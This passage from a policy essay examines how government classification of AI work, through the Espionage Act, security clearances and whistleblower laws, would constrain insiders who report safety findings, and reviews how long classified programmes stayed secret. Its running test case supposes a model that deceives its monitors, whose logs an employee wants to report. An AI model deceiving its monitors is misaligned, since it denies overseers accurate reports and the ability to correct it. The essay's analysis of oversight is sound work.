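It is doubtful how voluntary the system is in practice. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the agency examines unreleased models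 more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime."

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a companion to the June order, affects company staff more directly. It called for a classified annex by early September and told agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting personnel and securing data centres. The partnerships are voluntary and fall well short of the wiretaps in *AI 2027*, but they give the government a part in deciding who can be trusted inside a private company.

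| Kind of work | How secret is it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own research and safety tests | Confidential, not normally classified | Current practice |
| Military use on classified networks | Largely classified | Agreements in force with several companies |
| NSA cyber benchmarks and thresholds | Classified | In force |
| White House testing framework | Unclassified but unpublished | In force, officially voluntary |
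| High-security government computing facilities for AI | Probably classified in part | Planned, if Congress funds them |
| Power to block unsafe models | Not settled | Under discussion in the Senate |
| State-run or fully classified AI project | Mostly classified | Proposal only |

The Senate talks could move more testing into government. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A state-run AI project would be a much larger change. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted one in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), and in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. No such project has become policy. There appears to be no public count of AI company employees with security clearances, but the known agreements involve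 specific deployments and tests, not whole research teams.

### What classification changes for an insider

An employee who leaks a company secret risks being fired and sued, and one who leaks classified information can also go to prison. The Espionage Act punishes unauthorised disclosure of national defence information with up to ten years in prison for each count, and American courts haven't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. A separate law with the same maximum covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, which could apply to leaks about models that are good at breaking encryption.

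| | Company secret | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk of going to the press | Dismissal and a lawsuit | Prison, as well as dismissal |
| Who can receive a lawful report | Managers, regulators and others named in the statutes | Only people authorised to see the information |
| After leaving the job | The contract still applies | The duty is usually lifelong, and officials may have to review writings first |
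| Loss of access | The company decides | The government can also withdraw the clearance |

Losing a security clearance can end a career in the field without a trial. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a lawful report, but appeals go to inspectors general and agency heads, not a jury.

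People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit relevant writings for review before publishing them. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it. A cleared safety researcher who resigned might have to send officials a draft before publishing even a warning as general as Jacob Coxon's.

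Insiders have far fewer lawful ways to report a finding once it is classified. A cleared employee can go to an inspector general, the watchdog inside a federal agency. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the inspector general normally has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Neither California's attorney general nor the EU's AI Office has to act within three weeks. But the complaint must concern an intelligence activity, and a private company's decision to shelve a safety result may not qualify.

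This route once led to enormous publicity. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed. The public could read most of it 45 days after it was filed, and the officer didn't have to give a classified document to a newspaper. It helped that one party in Congress badly wanted to see the complaint. A report about a model's behaviour might not attract the same interest.

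The whistleblower law that protects employees of federal contractors doesn't cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, or anything the employee discovered while working for such an agency under contract. Another law protects intelligence contractors' staff who tell an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch, so the employee can't sue. A company that voluntarily gives the NSA a model may not be a contractor, which could leave its staff outside both laws.

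SB 53 does little to help employees who want to report classified findings. California's attorney general has no general right to see federal secrets, so an employee who sent classified logs to the state hotline could be committing a crime. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act similarly doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself an offence, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors as well as officials.

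### Can the government classify a company's own work?

The US government generally can't classify a safety finding that an AI company makes with its own money and staff, such as the discovery that a model is deceptive. Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment, although this rule is hard to enforce when few people can see what they have classified.

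Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design them or produce their fuel is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person with no government connection. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the rule to a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed.

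Courts have never fully settled whether the Constitution allows the government to stop people from publishing nuclear weapons information they worked out without access to classified documents. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing such an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

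The Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI company if a safety test led a model to work out details of a nuclear bomb. Leaking the transcript would then carry legal as well as practical risks. But the Act doesn't cover deception, loss of control or cyberattacks. Congress would have to pass a new law to make such findings "born secret" (classified from the moment they are created), and that law would face a First Amendment challenge.

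Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also order an inventor not to disclose what is in a patent application if publication would harm national security. More than 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years, some of them on inventions the government didn't fund. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, but withdrew it within two months, after protests. These orders apply only to patent applications, though, and companies don't file those for safety findings such as the discovery that a model lies.

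Officials have less formal ways to keep a private finding quiet. They can ask the company to keep it secret, or make secrecy a condition of a contract. They can also treat a model as a controlled export, which is likely for models the NSA designates under the June order, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A company that depends on government goodwill may agree to a request it could legally refuse. Its employees would then be keeping an ordinary company secret but might believe it was classified.

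### The test case under government secrecy

The logs in the test case come from a private company's internal use of its own model. They aren't classified, so classification doesn't change the employee's position under SB 53. Giving the NSA a copy wouldn't make the company's logs government property, though anything the NSA wrote about them could be classified. An employee who wasn't sure could look for the markings that classified documents are supposed to carry, or consult a lawyer without showing the lawyer the logs.

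Suppose instead that the model deceives its monitors while cleared engineers from OpenAI or another company are running it on a military network. The logs would probably be classified because they would reveal what the military was doing. The engineers couldn't send the logs to the state, to METR staff without clearances, or even to most of their own company's safety team, but they could send them to a cleared colleague or the Defense Department's inspector general.

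The engineer might get around this by reproducing the deception on an ordinary task, outside the classified network. The new logs would belong to the company, and staff could study and report them in the usual way. The test would be risky if the idea for it came from classified details, so a careful engineer would ask a security officer first and might wait weeks for an answer.

The scenario in which an evaluation produces the alarming finding changes most if the government runs the evaluation. The results would belong to the government from the start, and the company might receive only a summary, so any leak would probably have to come from an official or a cleared contractor. The NSA's testers also might never check whether a model deceives its developer, because the agency's benchmarks are for cyber capabilities.

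| Where the deception appears | Are the logs likely to be classified? | Could the employee report to California? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company use | No | Yes, under SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
| The company's own safety evaluation | No | Yes, if the employee is covered or the company broke a rule |
| A military network | Yes | No |
| A classified government evaluation | Yes | No |
| A fully classified national project | Yes | No |

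Current law doesn't put the companies' main research in the last row. A national project like the one Aschenbrenner imagined would put nearly all the important work there.

### Do classified programmes stay secret?

The history of classified programmes includes both very long silences and very fast leaks.

| Secret | How long the public didn't know | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 3 years | The US government announced it |
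| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park | Nearly 30 years after the war | A former officer's book |
| British discovery of public-key cryptography | About 27 years | An official announcement |
| NSA wiretapping without warrants | About 4 years | A leak to the New York Times |
| PRISM | About 6 years | Edward Snowden |
| Plan to spy on UN delegations before the Iraq War | About 1 month | Katharine Gun |
| Report on Russian hacking before the 2016 election | About 1 month | Reality Winner |

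Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes in the Second World War, is the strongest evidence that large secrets can last. About 10,000 people worked there at its peak. If 5,000 of them knew enough to reveal the secret and kept quiet for 29 years, that makes 145,000 person-years without a leak. At a leak rate of 2 in 100,000 per person per year, the chance of no leak in that time would have been only about 5 percent, so the true rate was probably lower. However, most of the staff saw only a fragment of the work, and some partial accounts had appeared abroad. The staff were also proud of their work and thought that revealing it would help an enemy.

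The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the public while employing well over 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. It leaked more than its reputation suggests. Its security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, and Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design. In *AI 2027*, similarly, Chinese spies know about OpenBrain's best model while the American public doesn't. Secrecy can fail against a foreign government and still stop outsiders at home from calling for a slowdown.

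Two mathematical discoveries that were kept secret are closer to the case of AI. In the early 1970s, researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet. GCHQ didn't announce this until 1997, two decades after American academics discovered it independently. Researchers at IBM, a private company, found a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet about it until the early 1990s, when outsiders had already published the technique. Small groups of technical people can evidently keep a discovery secret for decades when they accept the reason for secrecy.

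Leakers have usually objected to what their government was doing. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, saw a message from the NSA asking for help with spying on UN delegations before a vote on war with Iraq. She leaked it, and the *Observer* printed it about a month after the NSA sent it, but the war went ahead. British prosecutors charged her but dropped the case. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, leaked a report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems within about a month of when it was written. Criminal law didn't deter either of them. Each had a single readable document about something urgent, which is close to the position of the whistleblower in *AI 2027*.

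Winner's case also shows how easily access records can identify a leaker. Investigators found that six people had printed the report, and that of the six, only Winner had been in email contact with the news outlet from her work computer. She received a prison sentence of more than five years.

Government officials leak constantly, yet Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the century or so after the Espionage Act became law in 1917. But many leaks come from senior officials whose superiors tolerate or encourage the leaking, and a junior researcher at an AI company can't count on the same tolerance.

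An insider who leaks to a newspaper can't control when it publishes. The *New York Times* held the wiretapping story for about a year before publishing it in December 2005, partly because the White House argued that publication would damage national security. An editor with a leaked log from a classified AI project would probably hear the same argument.

Like Grimes's three cases, this record leaves out every secret that is still hidden. The long silences in the table are known only because governments or participants eventually ended them. Still, classification seems to lower the chance of a leak in any given month without making one impossible, and it seems to work best when insiders agree with the secrecy.

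The White House testing framework offers a small modern comparison between classified and unclassified secrets. Only participating companies were supposed to see the unclassified part, but details reached the press within days, as the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* noted. The early reports didn't reveal the classified thresholds, but criminal penalties may not be the reason, since fewer people probably knew the thresholds.

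A more serious secret lasted for months in 2026. VandeHei reports that, in conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing unit that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it isn't clear whether all of them did. The public learned about the danger in early December, when the NSA issued a warning and OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

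This was an alarming finding about a catastrophic capability, and it seems to have stayed out of the press until officials and companies chose to speak. If 100 people knew for five months (about 42 person-years), then even at a leak rate of 1 percent per person per year, there was only a 34 percent chance of a leak. Staff also had two reasons to stay quiet, since publishing early could have helped attackers and they knew the government had been told. Those reasons don't apply to the employee in the test case, because the logs would help attackers much less and the managers have told nobody.
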